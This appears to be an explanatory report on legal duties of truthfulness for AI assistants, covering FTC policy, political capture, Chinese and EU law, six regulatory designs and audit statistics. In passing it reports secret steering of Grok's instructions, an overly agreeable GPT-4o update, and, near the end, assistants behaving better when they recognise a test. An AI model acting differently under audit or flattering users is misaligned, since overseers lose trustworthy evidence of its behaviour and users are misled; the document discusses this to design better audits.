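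Sayyed's reply relies on the FTC's own remedy, disclosure. If a company can avoid deception by disclosing what it does, a developer can adjust the predictions, tell the bank and obey both state and federal law, so the two do not conflict. This seems right for any state law that allows disclosure, and Public Knowledge and its co-signers say the FTC has not identified a law that requires deception. The FTC could still make a narrower argument, suggested by Arnold & Porter, that these state laws push developers to alter outputs in ways that are difficult to disclose fully.

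The ACLU disputes that making an algorithm fairer makes it less accurate. It describes a LinkedIn algorithm that favored men over women because the men searched for jobs more aggressively, although they were not better qualified. Correcting that algorithm would improve its recommendations. The ACLU also argues that choosing whom to hire is conduct, not speech, and that consumers may expect an AI tool to comply with discrimination law. These arguments don't defend a developer who lowers accuracy and hides it, but they remove the presumption that a change made for fairness is a distortion.

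No court has ruled on the preemption theory. On May 14, 2026, Colorado's governor signed a replacement law that relies mainly on notices to consumers. The FTC thinks it raises many of the same concerns. The state adopted its final regulations in November. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that, because of a lawsuit by xAI, the state's attorney general cannot enforce the law until 14 days after a court rules on any motion the company brings to block it.

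The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group that Broadband Breakfast quotes, told the FTC that it has no authority to override state law. The dispute matters beyond Colorado because, if the FTC won, one federal agency would decide which adjustments to an AI system count as distortions, and the states could no longer act on a different view.

### Whether a truth duty needs a judge of truth

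Someone has to judge a statement false before it can be punished, and governments routinely make such judgments. The FTC decided that Workado's detector was less accurate than advertised. It also enforces the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires companies that compile background reports to take reasonable care over accuracy. Under that law it acted against RealPage, whose automated tenant screening had wrongly linked some applicants to criminal records, and the ACLU notes a similar settlement with another tenant-screening company, RentGrow, in July 2026. Few people regard these cases as state control of the truth, because a court record shows whether a person has a conviction and the company can challenge the agency's finding before a judge.

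Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF object that the proposal would let the FTC decide which AI outputs are accurate enough. This is a fair objection to a general duty, but it has little force in cases A and C, where the shop's own rule and the election statute determine what is accurate.

Relying on official sources does not remove politics, however. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its website, which had long stated that vaccines do not cause autism, to say that this was not an evidence-based claim, although the studies had not changed. A law that required assistants to follow the agency's website on medical questions would have forced them to change their answers. A registration deadline in a statute is safer, because a government that wants a different date has to change the law openly.

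A duty of honesty, or a ban on secret steering, avoids part of the difficulty of deciding what is true because it focuses on what the company intended. An investigator who finds an instruction to praise a sponsor does not need to look further. But one who finds an instruction to "be balanced about the Revolution" has to decide whether balance distorts the facts, which requires a view of what the facts are.

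### Missouri's question about presidents

Politicians can judge whether AI answers are true even without a truth duty. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's Republican attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about an online experiment that had asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. Some had put Trump last. Bailey called these misleading answers to "a straightforward historical question" and demanded internal records on how the companies selected or suppressed material. Microsoft received a letter even though its Copilot had reportedly declined to rank anyone.

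Bailey's theory was close to the one the FTC adopted a year later. He reasoned that the companies had promised unbiased facts and delivered something else. But no record could show that a ranking of presidents was false, because a ranking is an opinion about how to weigh speeches, appointments and policies against one another.

An attorney general has to persuade a court before he can punish a company, and under the law on opinions he would very probably have lost this case. But a company that receives one of these letters still has to pay lawyers and search its files. It can avoid the next letter by making its chatbot refuse to compare presidents, or by making it speak more favorably of the president whose allies send the letters.

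### The independence of the FTC

Congress designed the FTC to resist this kind of pressure by giving it five seats and letting no party hold more than three. In March 2025 Trump dismissed its two Democratic members, and only two commissioners voted on the AI proposal. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Ferguson is also a vice chair of the White House's task force on AI. The agency proposed its policy because Trump told it to, and it took both the policy's subject and its main example of a bad law from his order.

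Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF ask what a later commission would do with the same power. It could find that a model's answers on climate science, vaccine safety or American history suppressed accurate information, and demand changes or disclaimers. This is plausible because the agency has already reversed itself under new leadership. In 2024, under a Democratic chair, it barred Rytr from offering an AI tool that could write fake customer reviews. In December 2025, under Ferguson, it cancelled the order.

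It would be unfair to call every such reversal regulatory capture. Voters elect presidents partly to change how agencies behave, and Rytr's case concerned what a company could sell, which reasonable officials disagree about. A standard of truth is different, because an election does not change what happened in a famine. Yet ordinary changes of government would be enough to change the official account every few years, even if nobody involved was corrupt.

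Congress can check an agency that goes too far. In 1978 the FTC proposed limits on television advertising of sugary foods to children. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) recalls that the *Washington Post* accused the agency of trying to become a "great national nanny" and that Congress cut back its powers. That check worked because Congress disagreed with the agency. It is a poor safeguard when the agency carries out the wishes of a president whose party controls Congress, though the Democrats will control the House from January 2027.

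### China's accuracy rule

China's government came close to imposing a literal duty of truth. In April 2023 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft measures for generative AI services offered to the public. Three months later, the regulator and six other agencies issued the final *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which took effect on August 15, 2023.

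| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Generated content | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers must be able to guarantee its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| False information | Forbidden | Forbidden where false and harmful |
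| Political content | Must reflect the "core socialist values"; no subversion of state power | Must uphold the "core socialist values"; no incitement to subvert state power |

The draft made every hallucination a violation, so no language model could have complied with it. The final version required only an effort to be accurate, which is close to the duty of reasonable care, but it kept the political rules as prohibitions. A 2024 technical standard had the same priorities. It listed 31 risks for providers to test for, beginning with breaches of the core socialist values, and treated inaccuracy as a concern mainly in sensitive services such as medical information. The Hangzhou court's decision on the wrong university information was similarly lenient about an ordinary error.

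China is weak evidence for the claim, sometimes made by critics of truth duties, that such duties lead to censorship. The government censored the internet long before it regulated chatbots, and it relaxed the accuracy rule while keeping the censorship. When Western journalists tried DeepSeek's assistant in January 2025, it declined to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, and an accuracy rule had nothing to do with that. The Chinese measures do show that an accuracy rule has little effect when it conflicts with a political one, since a provider there has to make its assistant more accurate, but an accurate account of 1989 could break the law.

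### Whether capture would be worse than the errors

The last part of the objection compares two harms that nobody has measured. Some algebra helps to show what the comparison depends on. Let B be the good that a truth duty does in a year when its judge is honest, and C the harm it does in a year when politicians control the judge. If they control the judge in a fraction q of years, the duty does more good than harm when

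(1 − q) × B > q × C

or, rearranged, when C/B is less than (1 − q)/q. If politicians control the judge one year in ten, the duty is worth having as long as a captured year does less than nine times as much harm as an honest year does good. At one year in three, the limit falls to two.

Opponents have good reason to think that C is large. Pew Research Center surveys, which the Foundation for Defense of Democracies cites, found that about half of American adults now use chatbots and that 60% read AI search summaries. An unregulated assistant's errors vary, with one user getting a wrong date and another a wrong price, but a captured judge would push every assistant towards the same falsehood on the subjects that decide elections. Voters who have heard only the approved account will find it harder to remove the officials responsible, so q could rise over time.

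The benefit and the danger of a duty to be truthful both depend on what it covers. Most of the danger comes from disputed subjects such as the famine or the ranking of presidents. Much of the benefit comes from subjects such as doses, deadlines and refund rules, where a government has little to gain. A duty limited to plain, recorded facts loses some of the benefit but avoids most of the danger. The objection from political control is very strong against a general duty of truth but fairly weak against a narrow one.

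### The people who already decide

The comparison also overlooks that assistants are subject to political control even without a legal duty to be truthful. Providers choose the training text, the human raters and the instructions, so they already decide what their assistants present as true. In May 2025 Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and started publishing the instructions. Users noticed because the replies were absurd, but they would probably have missed a change that affected only questions about South Africa.

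Unlike a government, an AI provider cannot fine its critics or forbid a rival's version of the facts, and a user who distrusts Grok can ask Claude. But only a few companies make the leading assistants, and users who cannot detect steering will not know to switch. This supports the FTC's basic idea that secret steering deceives people, whether or not the agency's examples are good ones.

Foreign governments have some influence too. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank in Washington, calls the proposal "an important step" but criticizes it for overlooking this influence. State media publish a great deal and rarely charge readers, so models learn from them and cite them. The foundation says its research found state-aligned media overrepresented in American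 models' answers about international conflicts. It wants the FTC to make companies label answers that rely heavily on sources from adversarial states, much as influencers must disclose payments.

A label of origin spares officials from deciding whether an answer is true, but somebody still has to decide which states are adversaries. The foundation lists Turkey, a NATO member, and Qatar, which hosts a major American air base, with China, Iran and Russia as countries that tailor propaganda to AI systems. An administration could add or remove countries as its alliances changed, and readers might take a label to mean that an accurate report was false.

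Governments also influence AI providers without imposing legal duties. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* describes a White House meeting in September 2026 at which AI companies signed a voluntary safety pledge. Though no statute required it, they also agreed to call AI "superintelligence" because Trump prefers the term. The FTC's investigation of several of these companies became public the same week. Rejecting a truth duty would deny politicians only one of several means of pressure.

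### Limiting the judge's power

Supporters of a duty have suggested ways to make capture less likely and less damaging. One is to punish only egregious falsehoods, such as a dose at twice the safe limit. To punish a plainly reasonable answer, a captured judge would then have to call it outrageous, and other people could see that it wasn't. But the subtle errors that worry Wachter and colleagues would go unpunished, as would Gemini's slightly wrong count of migrants. Limiting the duty to "egregious" falsehoods is also not enough by itself, since Bailey thought the ranking of presidents was a clear case. The limit works only if the judge must point to something specific that already existed when the assistant answered, such as a statute or a product's label.

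Another answer is to use several judges. Suppose there are three, each with a 10% chance of being under political control, and each able to catch 80% of egregious falsehoods when honest. If a penalty needs two votes, the chance that politicians control the result is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

and three honest judges would catch 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³, or about 90%, of the falsehoods. The panel is both harder to capture and better at its job than a single judge.

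The calculation assumes that the judges are independent, and the FTC shows how that can fail. One president dismissed two of its members in the same month. Judges appointed by different bodies, such as courts, state governments and professional associations, would be safer than three whom one official can remove. The law must also require the judges to agree before they penalise an assistant. If any one of 50 state attorneys general could penalise an assistant alone, and each had an independent 10% chance of acting for political reasons, the chance that at least one would do so would be above 99%. If judges compete and providers can choose among them, providers will prefer the most lenient. Credit rating agencies, paid by the sellers of mortgage securities, gave high grades to many securities that failed in 2008.

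It would also help if rulings about what is true did not bind later judges. American psychiatry classed homosexuality as a disorder until 1973, so a judge who followed the experts in 1970 would have penalised an assistant for denying it. With binding precedent, the assistant would have had to keep repeating the error until a higher court intervened, and rulings by a judge under a government's control would outlast that government. Without precedent, providers find it harder to predict what will be punished, and cautious ones will refuse more questions. A ruling could instead expire after a year or two unless somebody proved the facts again, which would be easy for a medicine dose and hard for a disputed history.

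## Ways to write the duty into law

A legislature that has limited the judge's power still has to decide whom the duty binds, what counts as a breach and what the consequences are. It could build on the many laws that already require some people to be accurate on some subjects. Wachter and colleagues searched European law for a duty that courts or lawmakers could extend to AI providers.

### What European law already requires

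Journalists in Europe have to report accurately, and schools have to teach in an objective and pluralistic way. Researchers may not fabricate results, archives have to keep correct records, and advertisers may not mislead consumers. Wachter and colleagues considered whether each of these duties could also cover providers of AI assistants.

Most existing legal duties to be truthful fit AI assistants badly. Several derive from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which mainly binds public bodies. Rules for researchers might cover the staff in OpenAI's laboratories without changing what ChatGPT tells its users. Rules for broadcasters are written for somebody with editorial control over each programme, which the developer of a video generator lacks. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, covers companies that store or pass on other people's content, whereas an assistant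 produces its own. Wachter and colleagues find archives and libraries the most promising comparison, because people use assistants to look up facts and history, but individual countries set most of the detailed rules for those institutions.

The gap has two causes. European law attaches duties of truth to particular roles, and an assistant fills parts of several. One set of rules covers websites with medical articles and another covers doctors, but a chatbot that turns such articles into personal advice fits neither fully. European law also gives remedies mainly to people who have suffered a definite loss, but the slow erosion of shared knowledge has no particular victim.

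Lawmakers could fill the gap, because the Charter lets them limit the freedom to run a business when this serves the public interest. In 2012, for example, the EU's Court of Justice upheld a rule against advertising wine as "easily digestible". Wachter and colleagues think a duty on AI providers could be justified in the same way, though they admit that careless speech does not easily fit the public interests that courts have accepted so far.

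### What has changed since 2024

European law has changed since that survey, but mostly without filling the gap. The transparency rules in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act took effect on August 2, 2026. Providers must design assistants so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious, and must mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that systems already on the market had until December 2 to add the marks, and that a breach can cost €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules when a company runs an assistant on its own model, as OpenAI does, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026). National authorities handle most other systems, such as a shop's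 chatbot. Seyfarth's *European Commission Press Release* (2026) notes that the rules also bind companies outside Europe if people in the EU use the output.

None of this requires an answer to be true. A deployer that publishes AI text to inform the public on a matter of public interest must disclose that AI produced it. Mondaq's *Yes, August 2 Still Matters* (2026) describes an exemption for text under human review or editorial control. If the disclosure rule covered the reply in case C, the reply would carry a label and still give the wrong date. The Act does require accuracy from high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, but a general assistant is not high-risk by default. Lawmakers have also postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

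The EU's General Data Protection Regulation comes closer to a duty of truth. A company that handles personal data must keep it accurate and take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors without delay. In 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained that ChatGPT gave a wrong birthday for a public figure and that OpenAI could not correct it. A year later it complained on behalf of a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his sons. A task force of European data protection authorities took the preliminary view in 2024 that warning users about errors does not satisfy the accuracy principle, a much stricter view than the Georgia court took of OpenAI's warnings. The principle protects only identifiable living people, so it covers an invented conviction but not a wrong dose, a wrong deadline or a one-sided history of people long dead.

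The AI Liability Directive, one of two directives still in draft when Wachter and colleagues wrote, would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a company's fault had caused a harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. The directive would probably have had little effect on general assistants anyway, because the presumption depended on the breach of an existing duty, and no existing duty required their answers to be true.

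The new Product Liability Directive did become law, and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defects, including software defects, without proof of fault. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. However, the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. The customer in case A lost only money, which it does not cover, and the voter and the student suffered none of these harms. The father in case B suffered a kind of harm that is covered, but the directive excludes information, so he would have to show that the wrong number was a defect in the software.

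### Six designs compared

The table lists six ways to fill the remaining gap. Few of the proposals specify remedies or judges, so those entries are partly suggestions.

| Design | Whom it binds | Breach | Who judges | Remedy | Useful speech lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of care over accuracy | Providers, and companies that build products on their models | Failing to take reasonable steps towards accurate, well-sourced answers | A regulator, then courts | Orders to improve, fines | Some, through hedging and refusals |
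| Certification and adjudication | Developers before release, operators afterwards | Too many negligent falsehoods, or a severe one | Certifiers and adjudicators | Loss of certificate, penalties that rise with severity | Possibly a lot, including unusual but correct views |
| Disclosure of aims | Anyone who steers an assistant | A hidden aim | An agency or court, from company records | Disclosure orders, fines | Little |
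| Voluntary accuracy promise | Companies that make one | Falling short of the promise | A court, agency or private body | Payment, loss of the right to advertise the promise | Almost none |
| Sector duties | Those whose assistants answer on health, law or elections | Contradicting a recorded rule or professional standard | Existing regulators and courts | Fines, damages | A lot in those sectors if providers withdraw |
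| Correction on notice | A provider that has received a complaint | Repeating the error after a deadline | The provider, then a court | Order to stop, fines for repeats | Some, when people complain about true answers |

### Care and certification

Wachter and colleagues propose a duty of care that would require providers to align their models with reliable and varied sources, so that a model does not just repeat the most common claims in its training text. Providers would report publicly on how they did this and consult local people about contentious topics. No single public or private body would decide what is true.

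The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin objects that the proposal leaves unclear what a developer would have to do. Wachter and colleagues criticise the AI Act because its procedures, such as model evaluations and adversarial testing, do not amount to a duty to tell the truth, yet describe their own account of truth as procedural. The objection is fair, though ordinary negligence law is just as vague, and courts decide what it requires case by case. A statute could also list minimum steps, such as testing answers about medicines, consulting official sources for facts that change, and keeping the test results. The demand for varied sources is harder to defend. To apply it to the famine in case D, a regulator would have to decide which schools of historians deserve a place, and that discretion makes a truth duty dangerous.

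Evans and colleagues propose judging an assistant by its statements. A certifier would test the system before release, and an adjudicator would later examine statements that people had challenged. The certifier can look for dangerous errors before anyone relies on them, but its questions may differ from those real users ask. The adjudicator works from real conversations, though usually after someone has been misled. Evans and colleagues would also have independent testers try to draw falsehoods from released systems, much as consumer groups test products.

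A certificate also has to cover the version of the assistant that people use. Providers change their assistants often, and an update like the one that made GPT-4o too agreeable in 2025 would need a new test. Evans and colleagues suggest testing minor updates on users' conversations with the previous version, if those users consent. They also propose several tiers of adjudication, beginning with cheap software that predicts what a full investigation would conclude. Full investigations would then be rare enough to involve subject experts, or a jury with time to study the question.

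The standard would rise as assistants improved. For especially dangerous uses, Evans and colleagues would set a minimum that does not depend on what current systems can do, even if it ruled out using assistants that way for years. They accept that some industries would find the standard easier to meet than others. A carmaker can easily prove its fuel consumption figures. A health agency that wanted its assistant to tell people in mid-2020 that COVID-19 was airborne would have risked a penalty for a claim that later proved right.

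Penalties would rise sharply with the severity of a falsehood, which Evans and colleagues measure by how obviously wrong the statement is. This is a poor guide to harm. An assistant that recommends a hundred times the safe dose of a medicine is further from the truth than one that recommends double, but the user would probably notice the larger error. A penalty that ignores consequences would also be the same whether the falsehood earned the company nothing or a million dollars, so the legislature would need to consider the company's gain as well.

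### Disclosure and voluntary promises

A disclosure rule would make companies reveal the aims they steer an assistant towards, and the FTC's proposed statement is one version of it. A statute could avoid that proposal's hardest question, whether a given aim makes answers less accurate, by listing the aims companies must disclose. These might include payment by an advertiser, instructions from a government, and orders to favour the company's own products. Companies would have to keep records of their training objectives and hidden instructions, because an investigator could not identify the aim from the answers. The rule would suppress little useful speech, but it would do nothing about honest errors.

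A voluntary promise burdens companies even less, because a company can limit it to subjects on which its assistant is reliable. A legal research service might promise that every case it cites exists, and pay customers when one does not. Evans and colleagues describe a similar system in which developers voluntarily seek certification and lose it if their assistant falls short. Voluntary promises also face the weakest constitutional objections. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, which oppose any federal accuracy standard for AI output, accept that the FTC has ample authority over companies' marketing claims.

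The weakness of a duty based on companies' own promises is that a company can decline to make any, and the general assistants' terms of service disclaim accuracy instead. Intermediaries such as app stores could change this by requiring certification for every assistant they sell, so that customers would benefit without looking for a certificate. But Apple or Google would then set the standard, with less public oversight than a regulator has.

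AI companies have already published commitments that look much like promises. In the constitution it released in January 2026 to guide Claude's training, Anthropic asks Claude to assert only what it believes to be true, and to avoid white lies and misleading true statements. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. These commitments concern honesty and non-deception more than truth, so a sincere mistake about a dose would not break them.

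Whether a user or regulator could act on a broken commitment depends on what the company promised. The FTC has long treated a broken privacy promise as deception. In 2014 it settled with Snapchat, which had told users that their messages disappeared although recipients could easily save them. A commitment about how a model should behave differs because it describes an aim. Anthropic acknowledges in the constitution that its training is imperfect, so one lie by Claude would not show that the company had misled anyone. But if Anthropic secretly decided to train Claude to praise a sponsor, it would be misleading people about its own intention, as the directors did in *Edgington v Fitzmaurice*.

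The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive offers a useful test for the remaining cases. Under the directive, a trader can mislead consumers by breaking a code of conduct if it has advertised that it is bound by the code and the commitment is firm and verifiable, not merely aspirational. A promise never to deny being an AI would be firm and easy to verify, but a promise to care about honesty would not. It is unclear whether a rule book that one company writes for itself counts as a code of conduct. A stricter law might also lead companies to publish vaguer documents or none.

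### Sector duties

Health, law and elections already have their own regulators and standards, which makes them natural places for a narrower duty. American states have so far concentrated on what a chatbot claims to be:

- California has forbidden AI systems since January 2026 to use titles or phrases that falsely imply a health care licence, and the rule covers developers as well as deployers.
- Illinois bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation.
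- Maine requires businesses to tell customers that they are dealing with a chatbot if a reasonable person might think it human.
- Utah denies a business the excuse that an AI system made the unlawful statement.

An assistant that doubled the dose could still comply with all four laws, as long as it did not call itself a doctor. In legal practice and elections, the duty still falls mainly on people. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. In Virginia, it is a crime to knowingly give registered voters false information about the date, time or place of an election in order to keep them from voting. The provider in case C would not be guilty of this crime because it did not know about the wrong date.

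A broader sector duty has to specify what triggers it. If it applies only to products sold for medical use, it doesn't cover the general assistant in case B. If it applies to any medical answer, providers of free assistants would have strong reasons to make them refuse medical questions, and people who can't afford a doctor would lose the most. A compromise would cover a short list of recorded facts, such as maximum doses, court filing deadlines and voting rules. An assistant asked for one of these would have to check the official source or send the user there, so the user would either get the right answer or know where to find it.

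### Correction on notice

The remaining design places no duty on providers until somebody reports an error. Germany's Federal Court of Justice adopted it in 2013 in a case about Google's autocomplete function, which had added "fraud" and "Scientology" to the name of a food supplement company's chairman, though he had no connection with either. Google argued in effect that the suggestions reflected other people's searches, but the court held that users expect them to have some real connection with the name. The court did not require Google to check suggestions in advance, but once Google knew of a violation, it had to prevent similar ones.

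Wachter and colleagues consider this case the best precedent in European law for a duty on AI providers, but a narrow one, because the claimant won by showing damage to his reputation. A statute could extend the rule to other errors and let public bodies send notices, so that an election office could report a wrong deadline.

Correcting a model is harder than deleting a suggestion. In the birthday complaint, OpenAI reportedly said that it could block answers about the person but not change the date itself. An assistant that consults current sources is easier to correct, but fixing its answer to one wording of a question may not fix its answers to others. The law would need to define when a repeated error counts as the same error, perhaps by having a tester ask the question in twenty different ways after the correction deadline. It should also require complainants to supply evidence, or businesses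 will use notices to remove accurate criticism.

### The four cases under each design

The table applies each design to the four test cases.

| Design | A. Refund rule | B. Medicine dose | C. Voting deadline | D. Historical event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Breach if nobody linked the assistant to the returns page | Breach if the provider skipped tests on children's doses | Breach if the assistant did not consult the official date | Breach if the sources were too narrow |
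| Certification and adjudication | Breach | Breach | Breach | Probably none |
| Disclosure of aims | None, unless the shop hid a sales aim | None | None, unless somebody steered the answer | Breach if the provider secretly chose the slant |
| Voluntary promise | Breach if the shop promised to honour its assistant's answers | Breach if the provider promised accuracy on medicine | Breach if the provider promised accuracy on elections | Nobody is likely to promise |
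| Sector duty | Not covered | Breach | Breach | Not covered |
| Correction on notice | Helps later customers | Too late for the child | Works if officials report the error quickly | No agreed error to correct |

Case A has the least need for a new law, because consumer protection law already makes the shop responsible. Correction on notice suits Case C unusually well because the reply is public, officials know the right date, and the provider can post a correction where the error appeared. An election office could even ask the main assistants about its deadlines every week and report what it finds.

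Payment after the event helps the child in case B only by making providers careful beforehand. The designs that require testing or checking in advance therefore fit this case best. Of these, the sector duty leaves officials the least discretion, because the maximum dose is printed on the packet.

Only the duty of care and the disclosure rule have much effect in case D. Under the duty of care, an official asks whether the historians were varied enough, while under the disclosure rule the official asks only whether the company chose a slant and hid it. The disclosure rule therefore does not cover one-sided answers that arise by accident from the training text, which may well be the more common kind.

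### Proving a breach

Any law that limits an assistant's error rate needs an audit to enforce it. Suppose the limit is 1%, and an auditor draws 1,000 answers at random and finds 12 negligent falsehoods. The observed rate is 1.2%, but another 1,000 answers would have given a different count. Statisticians express this doubt with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true rate in about 95% of such audits. A standard formula, due to Edwin Wilson, gives the two ends of the range for an observed share p among n answers:

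[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With z = 1.96, p = 0.012 and n = 1,000, the interval runs from about 0.7% to 2.1%. It includes the 1% limit, so the audit has not shown a breach. An assistant exactly at the limit would produce 12 or more falsehoods in roughly 30% of such audits.

On this test the auditor needs at least 17 falsehoods to prove a breach, and 3 or fewer to prove compliance. Any count from 4 to 16 proves neither, so the result depends on where the burden of proof lies. An adjudicator who must prove a breach would clear the assistant with 12 falsehoods, while a certifier who demands proof of compliance would reject it. The certifier would also reject an assistant with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, about three-quarters of the time.

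Larger samples make violations easier to prove, but small excesses over the limit require very large samples. An audit of 1,000 answers has nearly an 80% chance of catching an assistant whose true error rate is 2%. The auditor needs more than 20,000 answers for the same chance of catching one whose rate is 1.2%. A court could also accept weaker evidence, since civil cases usually require only that a claim be more likely true than not. If every error rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, finding 12 falsehoods in 1,000 answers would make it about 79% likely that the true rate exceeds 1%. That might justify an order to repeat the audit, though hardly a large fine.

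A random sample is likely to miss rare, dangerous errors. If one answer in 10,000 states a dangerous dose, an audit of 1,000 answers will find none about 90% of the time. The auditor therefore has to test medical answers separately, with many more questions about doses than a random sample would include.

Judges will also disagree about which answers are false. Suppose a second panel reviews the same 1,000 answers, agrees on 8 of the 12 falsehoods and adds 3 others. The panels agree on 993 answers overall, but on only 8 of the 15 that either marked as false. The rate is 0.8% if the law counts only falsehoods that both panels found and 1.5% if it counts those that either found, so the choice of rule decides whether the assistant exceeds the limit.

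Some disagreement over whether a statement is true comes from ambiguous wording. "Everest is the biggest mountain" is true if "biggest" means highest above sea level but false if it means largest by volume. Evans and colleagues suggest scoring the truth of each reading, weighting the scores by how likely a listener is to adopt that reading, and combining them. They also suggest having one group decide what a statement means and another check whether it is true, which would show whether a disagreement was about meaning or fact.

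Providers will adjust to whatever the auditor counts. If each of the 1,000 answers contains five claims, the 12 falsehoods amount to 0.24% of the claims. A provider that adds five obvious truths to every answer halves that rate without correcting anything. Counting the answers that contain a falsehood prevents this, but favours assistants that give short answers or refuse. An audit should therefore also report how many answerable questions the assistant declined.

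Grading by severity raises a similar problem, because many trivial errors can hide or outweigh a serious one. Evans and colleagues suggest giving each claim an accuracy score from 0 to 1 and counting its falsity as

(1 − accuracy)ᵃ

If the penalty for each claim is (1 − score)^a, then with a = 1, ten claims that score 0.9 count as much as one complete falsehood. With a = 3, it takes a thousand. The legislature, or the regulator it appoints, has to choose a before the audit, because a provider that knows its results will argue for whichever value lets it pass.

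An assistant may also behave better when it recognises a test, as some cars did in emissions tests. Auditors can reduce this risk by using ordinary accounts, imitating the way real users write, and spreading their questions over many weeks. They would still need to compare the results with a sample of real conversations that users had agreed to share, to find out whether the assistant treated auditors differently.
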